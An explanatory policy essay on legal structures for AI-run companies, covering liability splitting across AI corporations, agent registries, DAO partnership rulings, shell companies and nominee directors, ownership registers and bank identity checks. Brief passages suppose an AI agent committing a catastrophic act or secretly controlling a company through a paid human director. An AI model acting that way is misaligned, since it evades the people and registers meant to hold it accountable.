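Some writers support a broader ban. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre argue against machine corporations. Chesterman warns that making AI systems legal persons could reverse accountability by letting humans "hide behind synthetic fronts". He notes that a company's decisions can ultimately be traced to its human agents and shareholders, while an AI person's might not be. This concern is weaker for an AIC, which must have an owner, than for a company that owns itself. An essay in *The Regulatory Review* argues that blanket bans are premature. A more practical objection, which Ohio's bill illustrates,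 is that banning AI managers would mostly change who is listed as the manager.

### Many small companies, one faulty model

Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank takes an economic approach, asking who bears the cost when an AI company causes harm it can't pay for. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), his first concern is that AI companies cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can split one business among many of them.

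Suppose an owner runs 100 delivery robots and has $5 million. Every year one robot causes a $1 million accident. If a single company holds all the robots and the money, it can pay the victim in full. If the owner instead creates 100 companies, each with one robot and $50,000, the victim can collect only $50,000. The owner has invested the same $5 million but avoids 95 percent of the damages.

The split also gives the owner less reason to prevent accidents. Suppose better maintenance would prevent the accident and cost $300,000 a year. The single company would pay for it, because it would save $1 million. The owner of the 100 small companies would not, because it would save only $50,000. Putting five robots in each company would not help much, since each company would then have $250,000, which is still less than the maintenance costs. Zucca likewise finds that companies of "a few units" keep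 most of the liability shield.

He concludes that capital requirements for each company become ineffective. Arbel and colleagues are less worried. They expect the cost of registering and funding each company to discourage splitting, and they note that AT&T has not created millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. Who is right depends on the type of capital rule. If every company had to hold $1 million, splitting the robot business into 100 companies would require $100 million. If each company only needed enough for its own share of the business, splitting would cost almost nothing extra. Delaware's draft uses both tests, so the unknown minimum matters a great deal. The sandbox would also make splitting awkward, because each innovation needs a separate application, but Patibanda-Sanchez hopes eventually to move AICs out of the sandbox and into ordinary law.

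Zucca's second concern is that many AI companies run on the same model. Insurance normally works because accidents happen to different customers at different times. Suppose 1,000 companies, each with $50,000, use one model, and every year there is a 1-in-400 chance that a defect in it makes all of them cause a $1 million loss each. In the year that happens, the victims lose $1 billion, the companies have $50 million between them, and an insurer that covered them all would receive every claim at once.

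The individual companies could do little to prevent this, because only the developer can fix the model. The defect costs an average of $2.5 million a year, so removing it would be worth spending up to that much. But a developer that expected to pay only 5 percent of the damage would have reason to spend no more than $125,000. Zucca takes the 5 percent figure from finance, where firms that package loans for sale to investors must keep at least that share of the risk. He uses it to show how far existing practice is from what he recommends. In this example, the developer would have to bear nearly all of the $950 million that the companies could not pay. If nobody could observe how much safety work it had done, it would have to bear the full $1 billion.

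Ordinary solvency rules would not fix the problem. Insurance regulators use a 99.5 percent standard, which requires insurers to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. A 1-in-400 disaster can fall outside that standard, so a developer that made such a disaster even rarer would have to hold just as much capital.

Zucca proposes combining the liabilities of companies under common control and making developers pay for defects in their models, with capital set aside for the purpose. The first measure would restore the robot owner's incentive to pay for maintenance, because a victim could claim against the whole $5 million. Delaware's draft contains neither measure. It sets capital requirements only for the AIC and the company that applies to own it, and the model's developer may be a different firm.

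### Registering every agent

In *Agents, Inc.*, Wharton business school professor Kevin Werbach has proposed a registry for AI agents, combined with bonds. A bond is money that someone commits in advance so that claimants can collect even if the company has no assets. A bond that is too small would still leave victims without full compensation, however. If a company had a $50,000 bond for each robot, the victim of a $1 million accident would be just as badly off as if the company had $50,000 of capital.

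The A-corp proposed by Arbel and colleagues would also rely on a public registry. Its human owners would have to disclose their names, and a change of owner would take effect only once the registry recorded it. These rules would settle the matter that Delaware leaves to its committee.

An A-corp would act through a digital key. The agent in charge would hold the master key and issue limited permissions to other agents, such as to spend up to $100. A bank or supplier could check a permission against the registry in a fraction of a second. Anything done with a valid permission would bind the company, even if a subordinate agent did it. Arbel and colleagues expect this to make the agents in charge careful about whom they trust, since the company could lose its assets if they choose badly. That reasoning works best for ordinary commercial wrongs. It offers little protection against an agent that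 would have no further use for the company after a single catastrophic act.

The owners would normally have limited liability. Arbel and colleagues defend this partly as a way to attract users, and say they would reconsider if experience showed that owners should pay more. But they don't expect incentives alone to be enough, because a pedestrian hit by a company's vehicle didn't choose to deal with that company, and a money launderer prefers a partner who asks no questions. So they would eventually make registration compulsory for AI agents that take significant actions in public, and require businesses to check for it. A business that failed to check could share liability for the harm.

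Arbel and colleagues would in effect permit AI-run companies and forbid AI agents to operate outside them. This addresses the selection problem in Delaware's voluntary trial but would place some burden on ordinary users. People could still shop for themselves, but an AI assistant that shopped for them would need an A-corp's credentials. A small charity whose directors are already on record might have to register a second entity to let its AI agents place orders. Arbel and colleagues also describe a lighter version, limited to areas such as finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure, which would spare most households and small groups.

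Either version would depend on the businesses that sell to AI agents. Arbel and colleagues argue that an unregistered agent would have trouble buying computing power, because sellers would rather deal with a customer they can sue. That is plausible for a large cloud company that bills monthly, but a seller who takes payment in advance has much less need to sue.

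## What happens when a group organises through code instead of a registered company?

People form a company by filing papers with a state. Members of a decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, try to organise without registering. They hold tokens, vote with them online and keep their money in a program that pays out according to the votes. The lawyer David Hoppe (2026), in *What Are the Legal Risks of Running a DAO*, ranks DAOs among the most radical shifts in how people design organisations. In three cases since 2022, federal judges in California have treated DAOs as groups of people that others can sue, and in two of those cases they let claims against individual members go ahead.

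### Tokens, votes and a treasury

A DAO runs on a blockchain, a record of transactions that many computers share. Suppose some strangers want to fund a free video game together.

1. The founders publish programs, called smart contracts, on the blockchain. One of them holds the group's money, known as the treasury.
2. The founders create tokens and sell them or give them away. Each token usually carries one vote. A holder appears on the blockchain as a wallet address, which does not reveal a name.
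3. A holder proposes a payment, say $40,000 to an artist.
4. The holders argue about it in an online forum and then vote. Somebody with 10,000 tokens has 10,000 votes.
5. If the proposal gets enough votes, the program sends the money to the artist's wallet. No bank or treasurer has to approve it.

DAOs are less autonomous in practice than their name suggests, because people still have to write the code, fix it and answer customers. A few early investors may also hold enough tokens to decide every vote.

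### The partnership nobody meant to form

The founders of the game DAO may have created a legal entity without meaning to. Under California law, people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners form a general partnership "whether or not the persons intend to form a partnership". Most other states have much the same rule. The two friends who ran an unregistered bakery formed this kind of partnership.

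Each general partner is liable for all the partnership's debts, so a creditor can collect the whole amount from any one of them. Suppose a DAO has $2 million in its treasury and loses a lawsuit for $10 million. Priya holds 1 percent of the tokens, worth $5,000, and a court has found that she is a partner. The creditor would normally have to take the treasury first, which leaves $8 million unpaid. If Priya is the only partner the creditor can find, it can pursue her for the full $8 million.

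If the partners had agreed to share losses according to their tokens, Priya's share would be $80,000. She could sue the other partners for the remaining $7.92 million, but she may know them only as wallet addresses. If the DAO had been a registered company, she would ordinarily have lost only her $5,000.

In California, a new partner is not personally liable for debts the partnership incurred before they joined, but can be liable for debts incurred afterwards. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, therefore overstates the risk there when it warns that someone who buys tokens from an earlier holder could take on unlimited exposure to the DAO's old liabilities.

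### Serving a lawsuit through a chat box

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, brought the case that produced the first of these rulings. The company bZeroX ran software that let people bet on cryptocurrency prices with borrowed money. It had not registered with the CFTC or checked who its customers were. In August 2021 its founders, Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner, transferred control to a DAO, which later took the name Ooki DAO. The software worked as before, and the DAO went on collecting fees.

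In September 2022 the CFTC settled with bZeroX and its founders and sued Ooki DAO. A lawsuit cannot go ahead until the defendant has received the papers, but Ooki DAO had no address or officers. So the CFTC sent the papers through the help chat box on the DAO's website and posted a notice in its forum. Judge William Orrick (2022) approved this method on October 3.

Four crypto groups and investors, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, asked Judge Orrick to reconsider. They argued that a DAO is a technology and that suing one is like suing the internet. Orrick rejected this argument in the *Order Concluding That Service Has Been Achieved* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2022). The founders had given the DAO the software's administrator keys, which could be used to change the code, pause trading and move customers' funds. Token holders voted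 on how to use them. Orrick reasoned that because the CFTC could have sued the company for what it did with those keys, it could also sue the DAO.

He concluded that the token holders formed an unincorporated association, which in California means a group of people who join by mutual consent for a common lawful purpose. He thought the association probably included holders who never voted, because nobody had suggested any reason to hold a token except to vote. The omission was surprising, since many people buy tokens hoping to sell them for more.

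The missing address was a harder problem, because California's usual procedure for serving associations involves mailing the papers to the last known address. Orrick relied instead on a fallback rule that allows any method "reasonably calculated to give actual notice". He had good evidence that the chat box had worked, because somebody soon wrote in the forum about the lawsuit and what to do next. He had also learned at a hearing that Bean and Kistner held tokens. His *Order to Serve Individuals or Show Cause* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2022) directed the CFTC to serve them as well, and it did.

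Nobody appeared to defend the DAO, so Judge Orrick ruled against it by default in June 2023. In Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case*, a lawyer at the crypto firm Grayscale suggested that nobody came forward because anyone who did would have identified themselves as a member and might have become personally liable. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* (2023) imposed a penalty of $643,542, the maximum of $214,514 for each of three violations. The penalty applied to the DAO itself because the CFTC had not sued any token holder individually.

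Orrick also ordered the removal of the DAO's website, remarking that this might be the only way to give the ban any effect. According to *Statement of CFTC Division of Enforcement Director Ian McGinley* (2023), the order extended to firms that provided web hosting or domain names. Hosting firms cannot delete a smart contract from a blockchain, but most customers reach smart contracts through ordinary websites.

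### The $55 million theft

Less than three months after bZeroX handed over its software, one of the DAO's developers opened a Word document attached to a fraudulent email. A thief used it to get the developer's private key and took about $55 million of users' cryptocurrency. The DAO voted for a compensation plan, but the victims alleged that full repayment would take thousands of years. Nineteen of them, who had lost $1.7 million in total, sued for negligence, arguing that the DAO was a general partnership and that every token holder was a partner.

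In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), Judge Larry Burns of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California found it plausible that the DAO's token holders were partners in a general partnership. The holders could vote on how to run the business and on whether to pay themselves from the treasury, much as a company pays dividends. The defendants argued that unlimited liability for every holder would be a radical expansion of partnership law. Burns replied that the founders had chosen not to register an LLC, and he quoted bZx co-founder Kyle Kistner's explanation that regulators would find nothing to enforce "because we've given it all to the community".

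The claims against Kistner and two investors, Hashed International and AGE Crypto, could continue. Burns dismissed the claims against bZeroX, which had dissolved before the theft, and another of the founders' companies, because nobody had alleged that either held tokens. He also dismissed the claims against Bean, although he found it plausible that Bean had been a token holder.

The court was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so it had to assume that the plaintiffs' alleged facts were true. The law firm Dechert's *Federal Court Holds DAO Members Can Be Treated as General Partners* warns against hasty inferences for that reason, and notes that the court seemed especially critical of Kistner's comments. A court might be more sympathetic to a DAO whose founders had never boasted about avoiding regulators, but it would still apply the same California definition of a partnership.

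### Which token holders are partners?

Lido DAO is a much larger business. It pools customers' Ether, a cryptocurrency, and puts it up as collateral for the right to help verify transactions on the Ethereum blockchain. Customers get 90 percent of the rewards, and Lido keeps 5 percent. Andrew Samuels bought about 132 of Lido's own tokens on an exchange in 2023, sold them at a loss and sued, arguing that Lido should have registered them as securities.

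One of Lido's founders lived in Cyprus and another in the Cocos Islands, and the third's location was unknown. Samuels therefore also sued four investment firms that had bought Lido tokens. The company Dolphin CL appeared in court to argue that Lido was only software and could not have employees because it was not a legal entity. In *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024), Judge Vince Chhabria called the argument about employees circular. According to the complaint, Lido had a treasury, made decisions by vote and had hired more than 70 people.

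Chhabria ruled that Samuels had adequately alleged a general partnership. He then considered the firms one at a time:

- **Paradigm** had bought 100 million tokens, a tenth of the total, and had helped to guide Lido's development. It stayed in the case.
- **Andreessen Horowitz** had bought $70 million worth and announced that it would take part in governance. It stayed in too.
- **Dragonfly** was a closer call. It had used its tokens to vote for Lido to sell it more tokens, and said it looked forward to being more active. It also stayed in.
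- **Robot Ventures** had bought tokens and praised Lido, but Samuels did not allege that it had done anything to run the DAO. Chhabria dismissed it.

Samuels's theory was narrower than the one in the bZx case. He argued that the partners were those who could participate meaningfully in the business, so a person with only a few tokens would not be one. Chhabria accepted this for the time being, but said the evidence might show a smaller partnership of only the founders, or a larger one that included every holder.

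Miles Jennings, general counsel of Andreessen Horowitz's crypto arm, said that even posting in a forum could now be enough to make somebody liable (The Defiant, *California Rules Governance Participants Are Liable for Lido DAO's Actions*). His firm was a defendant, and the dismissal of Robot Ventures suggests that he overstated the danger. But a small holder who votes regularly could still be held liable. A lawyer quoted by DL News pointed out that the decision only let the case proceed and does not bind other courts. None of the rulings in the three cases ordered an individual token holder to pay a DAO's debts.

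### Why DAOs began to register

The rulings made DAOs easier to sue but did little to help them do business. A landlord wants a tenant it can identify, a bank has to know who controls an account, and an employer needs a tax number. A trademark application needs an owner and somebody to sign it. An unincorporated association may be legally able to do some of these things, but an anonymous one will struggle to persuade anybody to deal with it.

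Many DAOs have used a separate company or foundation, sometimes registered abroad, for jobs such as signing a lease. Lido's founders set up companies to run a website, and those companies repeatedly denied in their legal documents that they controlled Lido. Judge Chhabria held that the companies' existence did not rule out a partnership. A separate company can therefore sign a lease without protecting the token holders, who also have to trust it to carry out their votes.

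Some US states now offer DAOs their own legal form, and JD Supra's *DAO or Dare* mentions Wyoming's and Utah's. Since 2021 Wyoming has let a DAO register as a type of LLC. Somebody must file the papers, appoint a registered agent in the state and identify the smart contracts that help run the company. The public filing does not have to name the members. The company dissolves if it goes a year without approving a proposal or taking any action. Tennessee passed a similar law in 2022. Utah's act, which took effect in 2024, also requires a registered agent but sets more requirements for the software, including that the code be public and tested.

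Wyoming added a second legal form in 2024, the decentralised unincorporated nonprofit association, or DUNA. It needs at least 100 members and a common non-profit purpose, so the health charity's three founders would have to find 97 more people. A DUNA can exist without filing anything, although it may register an agent to receive lawsuits. It can run a business and pay members a reasonable amount for their work, but it cannot distribute profits as dividends. Membership alone does not make someone liable for its debts. In California, a bill to create a legal form for non-profit DAOs failed in the legislature, according to *Is A DAO A General Partnership, Unincorporated Association, Or Nothing At All*.

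State recognition does not determine how a DAO is taxed federally. The IRS normally treats an unincorporated business with several owners as a partnership, which must report each partner's share of the income. A DAO can't do that if it knows most of its owners only as wallet addresses. It can choose to pay tax as a corporation instead and file one return, but it still needs a human responsible party to get a tax number.

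In September 2025, token holders of Uniswap, one of the largest cryptocurrency exchanges run by smart contracts, voted to adopt a decentralised unincorporated nonprofit association (DUNA) as its legal structure. They set aside about $16.5 million worth of tokens for past taxes and legal defence. They also engaged a Wyoming firm to handle tax filings, which gave the organisation someone to deal with the tax authorities while letting holders stay anonymous to one another.

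### AI agents with votes

A DAO's voting program checks whether a wallet holds tokens, not who or what controls the wallet. An AI agent whose wallet holds tokens can therefore vote without using anyone else's name. Token holders can also authorise an agent to trade with part of the treasury. A fund launched in 2024 as ai16z was designed around an AI agent that would choose investments after weighing tips from token holders.

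The California cases suggest that if such an agent caused harm while voting with a customer's tokens, the customer would be the person a court would most likely treat as a partner. The law would be harder to apply to a DAO in which AI agents held all the tokens for themselves, because both a partnership and an unincorporated association require two or more persons. Orrick found that requirement easy to satisfy partly because nobody argued that Ooki's token holders were not persons. Chhabria rejected the claim that Lido was only software, because the complaint described an organisation run by people.

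If software ran everything, a victim might have no organisation to sue. The victim could still sue anyone who had carelessly built or launched the software, and a regulator could try to have the software's website removed. The DAO statutes would not help such a group register, because they too assume that an organisation's members are legal persons.

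## How well do shell companies and nominees hide who is in charge?

People used registered companies to hide their identities long before members of a DAO could use wallet addresses to do so. A shell company has no real business of its own. Most have a lawful purpose, such as holding shares in other businesses. They become a problem for investigators and creditors when nobody can find the beneficial owner, the human who ultimately owns or controls the company.

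### Layers and stand-ins

Owners can hide behind layers of companies. *The Role of Beneficial Ownership Transparency in the Hard Power Era*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes how China's foreign exchange authority acquired stakes in European businesses, including gas distributors and fibre-optic companies. The authority used seven shell companies in the British Virgin Islands, which controlled 28 holding companies in Luxembourg. An investigator who starts at the bottom finds the name of another company and has to ask a second country for its records, then perhaps a third. If any company's records are missing or false, the investigator can't trace the owner past that company.

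An owner can also use a nominee, who is listed as director or shareholder on the owner's behalf. Corporate service providers, the firms that form companies for customers, often also supply nominees. The nominee typically agrees in private to follow the customer's instructions, so the public record correctly names the director but does not show who makes the decisions.

A nominee director takes on the risk that comes with the position. In December 2009 the authorities in Bangkok searched a plane and found North Korean weapons on their way to Iran. Findley, Nielson and Sharman explain in *Global Shell Games* that a New Zealand shell company had leased the plane, and that no information existed on who controlled the company. Its director, Lu Zhang, was a nominee. According to a book of the same title by Findley and colleagues, a New Zealand court convicted her on 74 counts of giving a false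 address, but soon released her once it was clear that she knew of no other crimes. Everything else the firm behind the company had done was legal in New Zealand.

### The Global Shell Games experiment

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, requires countries to ensure that their authorities can find out who owns a company. In the early 2010s almost no government register held this information, so the system depended on corporate service providers asking their customers for identification. Findley, Nielson and Sharman, three political scientists, tested whether the providers did this.

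The researchers invented 21 consultants and sent 7,466 emails in their names to 3,773 providers in 182 countries. Each consultant wanted a company, stressed confidentiality and usually asked which identity documents the provider required. The researchers randomly varied the rest:

- **Low risk.** The consultant came from a country with little corruption, such as Sweden or New Zealand. These emails were the baseline for comparison.
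- **Corruption.** The consultant came from a country such as Uzbekistan or Equatorial Guinea and worked in government procurement. One wanted privacy "in case of any complications down the road".
- **Terrorism.** The consultant was a citizen of Lebanon, Pakistan, Palestine or Yemen and worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities.
- **Rules.** The consultant mentioned that international standards require identification, and in some versions that providers could face penalties.
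- **Extra money.** The consultant offered to pay a premium for confidentiality.

In 48 percent of their replies, the providers did not ask for proper identification, meaning a certified copy of a government photo document. This includes the 22 percent in which they asked for no identity documents at all. In an earlier exercise, one provider described its approach to confidentiality: "no information is taken, so none can be given."

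Findley and colleagues also calculated a "Dodgy Shopping Count", the average number of providers a customer would have to approach before one offered a company without asking for any identification. A higher count means anonymous companies are harder to get. The count was 25.2 in tax havens, 12 in developing countries and 7.8 in rich ones. No provider in Jersey, the Cayman Islands or the Bahamas made such an offer. Since developing countries did better than rich ones, cost is probably not the main obstacle to enforcing the rules.

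American providers did especially badly. Many never replied. Of those that did, 41.5 percent asked for no identity documents, compared with 16.5 percent in the international sample. Only ten of the 1,722 providers in the American sample asked for certified documents. Wyoming, Delaware and Nevada, which attract many foreign customers, were among the worst states.

Obvious signs of corruption made almost no difference. Outside the United States, the count was 11.5 for the low-risk consultants and 11.3 for those who seemed corrupt. It rose to 18.5 for the possible terrorists, mostly because fewer providers replied. Mentioning the FATF did not change the count significantly, but telling American providers that the IRS enforced the rules raised it from 9 to 13.2. This suggests that providers respond to an enforcer they fear.

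The results for extra money are weaker than the researchers' summary suggests, which says that a significant share of providers "can be bribed". Offering to pay more reduced the proportion of emails that led to a request for certified documents from 18.9 to 14.2 percent. But the proportion that led a provider to offer a company without asking for identification also fell, though not by a statistically significant amount.

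The experiment measured what providers offered by email. The researchers bought no companies, so some providers might still have asked for a passport before filing the papers. Silence may also have been a polite way of refusing suspicious customers. To check, the researchers sent the silent firms a harmless message asking whether they were still in business, and more than 90 percent ignored that too.

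### Ten years of new rules

*Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports on a second round of about 5,400 approaches, made in 2020 and 2021. Many countries had tightened their rules since the first round. Providers offered a company without asking for identification in response to 10 percent of emails, up from 8.7 percent. The share that asked for certified documents fell from 9.7 to 5.6 percent, while outright refusals rose from 10.5 to 14.5 percent.

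The researchers call their comparison tentative because the second list of providers was longer and included different firms. The change is too small to prove that matters got worse, but there is little sign of improvement. The same core team ran both rounds. In a related experiment, *Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024) found that banks also barely distinguished risky shell companies from harmless ones.

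Stricter laws were only loosely associated with better behaviour by providers in the first round. The researchers scored each country's written rules and compared the scores with its providers' behaviour. They describe the relationship as relatively strong, but differences in the rules accounted for only about 17 percent of the variation in behaviour. The United States was the most important exception, as its providers behaved far worse than its laws would suggest.

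### The Corporate Transparency Act

Governments increasingly use registers that collect owners' names directly instead of relying on providers to keep them. The United States tried this with the Corporate Transparency Act, which Congress passed over President Trump's veto on January 1, 2021. It required most small companies to tell the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau, who owned or controlled them. Reporting began in January 2024 and covered about 32 million companies. The database was confidential, so a journalist or an unpaid supplier could not search it.

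The Act faced legal challenges almost from the start. In March 2024 a federal judge in Alabama ruled that Congress had exceeded its powers, partly because forming a company is not in itself commerce. Judges in Texas then blocked the reporting rule nationwide, and it was not fully back in force until February 18, 2025. Two weeks later the Treasury announced that it would stop enforcing the rule against Americans and American companies, and an interim rule exempted them that March.

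On December 16, 2025, the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed the Alabama ruling and upheld the Act. The court reasoned that the Act regulates economic activity "by effectively prohibiting anonymous business dealings", as quoted in Greenberg Traurig's *CTA Update*. It also held that the reporting requirement did not, on its face, violate the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches. The challengers asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, and Bloomberg Law's *GOP State Officials Urge High Court Corporate Disclosure Review* (2026) reports that more than two dozen Republican attorneys general supported them. The challengers' petition was still pending in August 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies*.

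Although the government had won the right to enforce the law, it no longer wanted to. On August 11, 2026, FinCEN made the exemption permanent and announced that it would delete what Americans had already reported. Only companies formed abroad and registered to do business in the United States still have to report, and only about their foreign owners. Randall (2026), in *FinCEN rule "essentially dead" for U.S. firms, compliance experts warn*, puts the number of companies that must report at about 28,000, compared with 32.5 million under the original rule. FinCEN is due to delete about 15 million reports by February 2027.

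The exemption from reporting owners to FinCEN depends on where a company was formed, not on who owns it. A foreigner who registers a foreign company in Wyoming must report. The same person could form a Wyoming LLC instead and report nothing to FinCEN. Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues note in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons* that banks must still identify the owners of a company that opens an account, but a company that only holds property may not need an account.

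On October 27, 2026, Oregon, Illinois and 19 other jurisdictions sued to overturn the rule. They argue that the Treasury cannot repeal an Act of Congress by exempting more than 99.9 percent of the companies it covers. The Treasury's best answer is that the Act lets it exempt any class of companies whose reports would not serve the public interest or be highly useful to investigators. The court will have to decide whether that power allows the Treasury to exempt nearly every company. The states' case against deleting the reports looks stronger, because the Act requires FinCEN to keep them for at least five years after a company terminates, and most of these companies still exist.

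A narrower federal rule required reports when a company or trust acquired a home without a mortgage, but a federal court in Texas set it aside on March 19, 2026 (Vetri and Stapp, 2026, *How Courts Are Clashing Over FinCEN Real Estate Rule*).

New York's ownership law for LLCs borrowed its definitions from the federal rules. When the Treasury exempted domestic companies from those rules, state legislators passed a bill to give the New York law its own definitions. Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it on December 19, 2025, objecting that it would impose a duty that federal law did not. The New York law therefore applies only to LLCs formed abroad, as Morgan Lewis' *Governor's Veto Limits NY LLC Transparency Act to Non-US LLCs* (2026) explains. *Confirmation Hochul Veto Has Wrecked Key NYS Anti-Money-Laundering Law* (2026), by Reinvent Albany, which campaigned for the bill, says that only 0.04 percent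 of LLCs in the United States are foreign. The Republican attorneys general, meanwhile, want the Supreme Court to leave the regulation of companies to the states.

### Britain and the European Union

Britain has kept its register public and started checking the names on it. For years people could file details without any checks, and Findley, Gullo and colleagues found an entry for a "Mr Jesus Christ" living in "Heaven". Since November 18, 2025, nobody can form a company until its directors have verified their identity with Companies House, the government registrar. "People with significant control", Britain's term for beneficial owners, have 14 days after the company's formation to do the same.

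Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026) reports that about 90 percent of live companies had complied with the identity checks after a year. The checks led to more than 75,000 corrections of personal data. Enforcement has been light so far. In September 2026 a London court fined three directors in the first prosecutions by the Insolvency Service, which investigates misconduct by directors. According to the Insolvency Service's *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026), the largest fine, £307, went to Marc Dillon, who had verified his own identity but knowingly let an unverified colleague continue as a director.

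These checks should make it much harder to use an invented or stolen identity. They do less against nominees, because a nominee is a real person with a genuine passport. The law requires companies to name whoever is really in control, including people who influence key decisions without owning shares, but an identity check cannot reveal an owner nobody has declared.

In 2015 the European Union ordered its members to set up registers of beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control companies, and in 2018 it opened these registers to everyone. The EU's Court of Justice struck down public access in November 2022, ruling that it violated owners' rights to privacy and data protection. At least eight countries immediately closed their registers to the public, according to Transparency International EU's *Public Access to Beneficial Ownership Registers in the European Union* (2026).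 The campaign group calls the privacy concerns overstated because registers do not list owners' wealth and usually let them give a work address.

On September 3, 2026, the Court of Justice of the European Union kept to its earlier position and ruled that Latvia could not publish the personal details of every shareholder in public companies for anyone to download. Its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-798/24* (2026) suggests limiting access to people who can show a legitimate interest.

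A newer EU directive follows that approach and presumes that journalists, campaigners and academics who work on money laundering have such an interest, so they should not need to argue for each search. Many governments have been slow to adopt it. Abbott Pugh (2026) reports in *Two months on* that the European Commission sent formal notices to 18 of the 27 member states on September 25 for missing deadlines or failing to report what they had done.

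A separate EU regulation will link the national registers and standardise who counts as an owner. Baker McKenzie's *European Union new UBO rules come into force* (2026) gives the threshold as 25 percent or more, while Britain's is more than 25 percent. Four siblings with equal shares would all count as owners under the EU's test, but none would qualify in Britain on shares alone. Under either test, five equal partners would appear on the register only if they controlled the company in some other way.

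### Did registers change behaviour?

The most suggestive evidence comes from Luxembourg, which opened its ownership register in 2019. In 2020, for the first time in the country's history, more companies deregistered than registered. Transparency International EU treats this as a sign of how much secrecy there had been. Some owners may well have closed their companies to avoid publicity, but 2020 was also the first year of the pandemic, and the figures do not show where the owners went next.

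Public registers have also helped outsiders find owners. In 2018 Transparency International's Czech branch used Slovakia's register to identify the Czech prime minister as the beneficiary of a major agricultural company. This is evidence that registers can expose people who declare their interests truthfully, but it is harder to know how many others lied.

The second round of Global Shell Games does not settle the question, because it tested whether providers asked for identity documents, and the registers of the time did not require any. Britain's new checks are a better test, but corrections to names and addresses measure data quality rather than how many criminals gave up. The American register had little time to produce evidence before the government began to dismantle it.

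### What AI makes cheaper

Even before AI agents, an anonymous company cost only a few hundred to a few thousand dollars. Running a hundred of them is harder, because each needs its own filings, invoices and correspondence, and perhaps its own distinct website. An AI agent can do most of that work. It could also contact 500 providers almost as easily as ten, so a Dodgy Shopping Count of 25 would offer little more protection than a count of 8. Countries where no provider offers anonymous companies would still be well protected.

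AI does not supply the human nominees, however. Suppose someone wants to control 100 British companies in secret and hires five nominees as directors. The public register would link each nominee to 20 companies, a pattern an investigator can find. Hiring 100 nominees would remove the pattern, but the organiser would have to find, pay and trust 100 people, any of whom could reveal the scheme.

Software can also search registers for shared addresses, near-identical wording or filings made minutes apart, and AI should make such searches easier. Whether AI helps investigators more than it helps people hiding their control of companies will depend on the records available. British investigators can compare more than 12 million verified appointments. American investigators can still demand records from banks and the companies themselves, but they will have much less to compare once FinCEN has deleted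 its reports.

### The human who signs for an AI

Suppose an AI system pays Rosa to be the only director and shareholder of a British company. She verifies her identity and then does whatever the system recommends. She looks like a nominee, but an ordinary nominee's customer can go to court to get the shares back, while an AI system could not sue Rosa even if she stopped using it and kept the company's money.

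If no other human is involved, a court would probably regard Rosa as the real owner, and the register would be correct. If a developer or customer controls the system, they may be the person with significant control, and Rosa would be a nominee in the usual sense. An investigator might then find the developer or customer by questioning her, as with any other nominee.

Either way, limited liability would normally protect Rosa from the company's debts. She would be responsible for any false statements she signed, as Zhang was. In the United States, a tax form that named her as the responsible party would be false if she had no real control over the company.

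Rosa could also be liable for failing to supervise the company. In 1981 New Jersey's highest court held a director, Lillian Pritchard, responsible for losses after her sons took more than $10 million of clients' money from the family's reinsurance brokerage. She had played almost no part in the business, and the court ruled that she should have read its accounts and objected. By the same reasoning, Rosa could not defend herself by saying she had left everything to the software.

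Criminal liability is less certain. Many offences require knowledge or intent, and Zhang went free because she did not know what her company was doing. An AI system that told Rosa very little could leave her in the same position. The offence used against Dillon might not apply either, since it concerns letting an unverified individual act as a director, and software is probably not an individual. Directors would be easier to prosecute if the law punished them for failing to take reasonable steps to control an AI system, regardless of what they knew.

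People who understand these risks are likely to charge for them. In the experiment, one American provider told a possible terrorist that it would not consider putting a name on the company and opening its bank accounts for less than $5,000 a month. The cheapest people to hire will often be those who understand the risks least, and they are unlikely to have enough money to compensate a victim.

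## How do banks and card networks decide who may hold and move money?

A company that Rosa fronts for an AI system would still need a bank account to pay most suppliers. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require a bank to identify its customers before serving them. These rules are part of a bank's anti-money-laundering (AML) duties, which also include monitoring customers' transactions and reporting anything suspicious. American states check almost nothing when they register a company, so a bank is often the first to ask who is behind it.

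### Opening an account

Suppose the three founders of the health charity set up a company to sell its software to clinics. Ana owns 60 percent of the shares, Ben 30 percent and Chloe 10 percent. Ben runs the business and applies for a bank account.

The bank first collects the company's name, address and tax number and checks that a state has registered it. American rules also require the bank to identify everyone who owns 25 percent or more of the company, plus one individual with significant responsibility for running it. Ana and Ben count as owners, and Ben can also fill the management role, so Chloe's name need not appear. The bank collects a date of birth, an address and an identification number for both of them. For an American, that number is generally a full Social Security number, according to FinCEN. The bank compares these details with a passport, a driving licence or a database.

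The resulting list has at most five names. The charity, which has no owners, has to name only its controlling person.

The bank must verify Ana's identity, but not that she owns 60 percent. It can normally accept Ben's word about her stake unless it knows something that casts doubt on it. A nominee with a genuine passport can therefore pass the check, just as in Britain's company register.

Next the bank rates the risk that the customer will launder money. A software company with local clients would rate low. A business that handles a lot of cash, or sends money to countries with weak controls, would rate higher and might have to show contracts or explain where its money came from. A rule that FinCEN proposed in April 2026 would have banks direct more attention and resources towards riskier customers, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements*.

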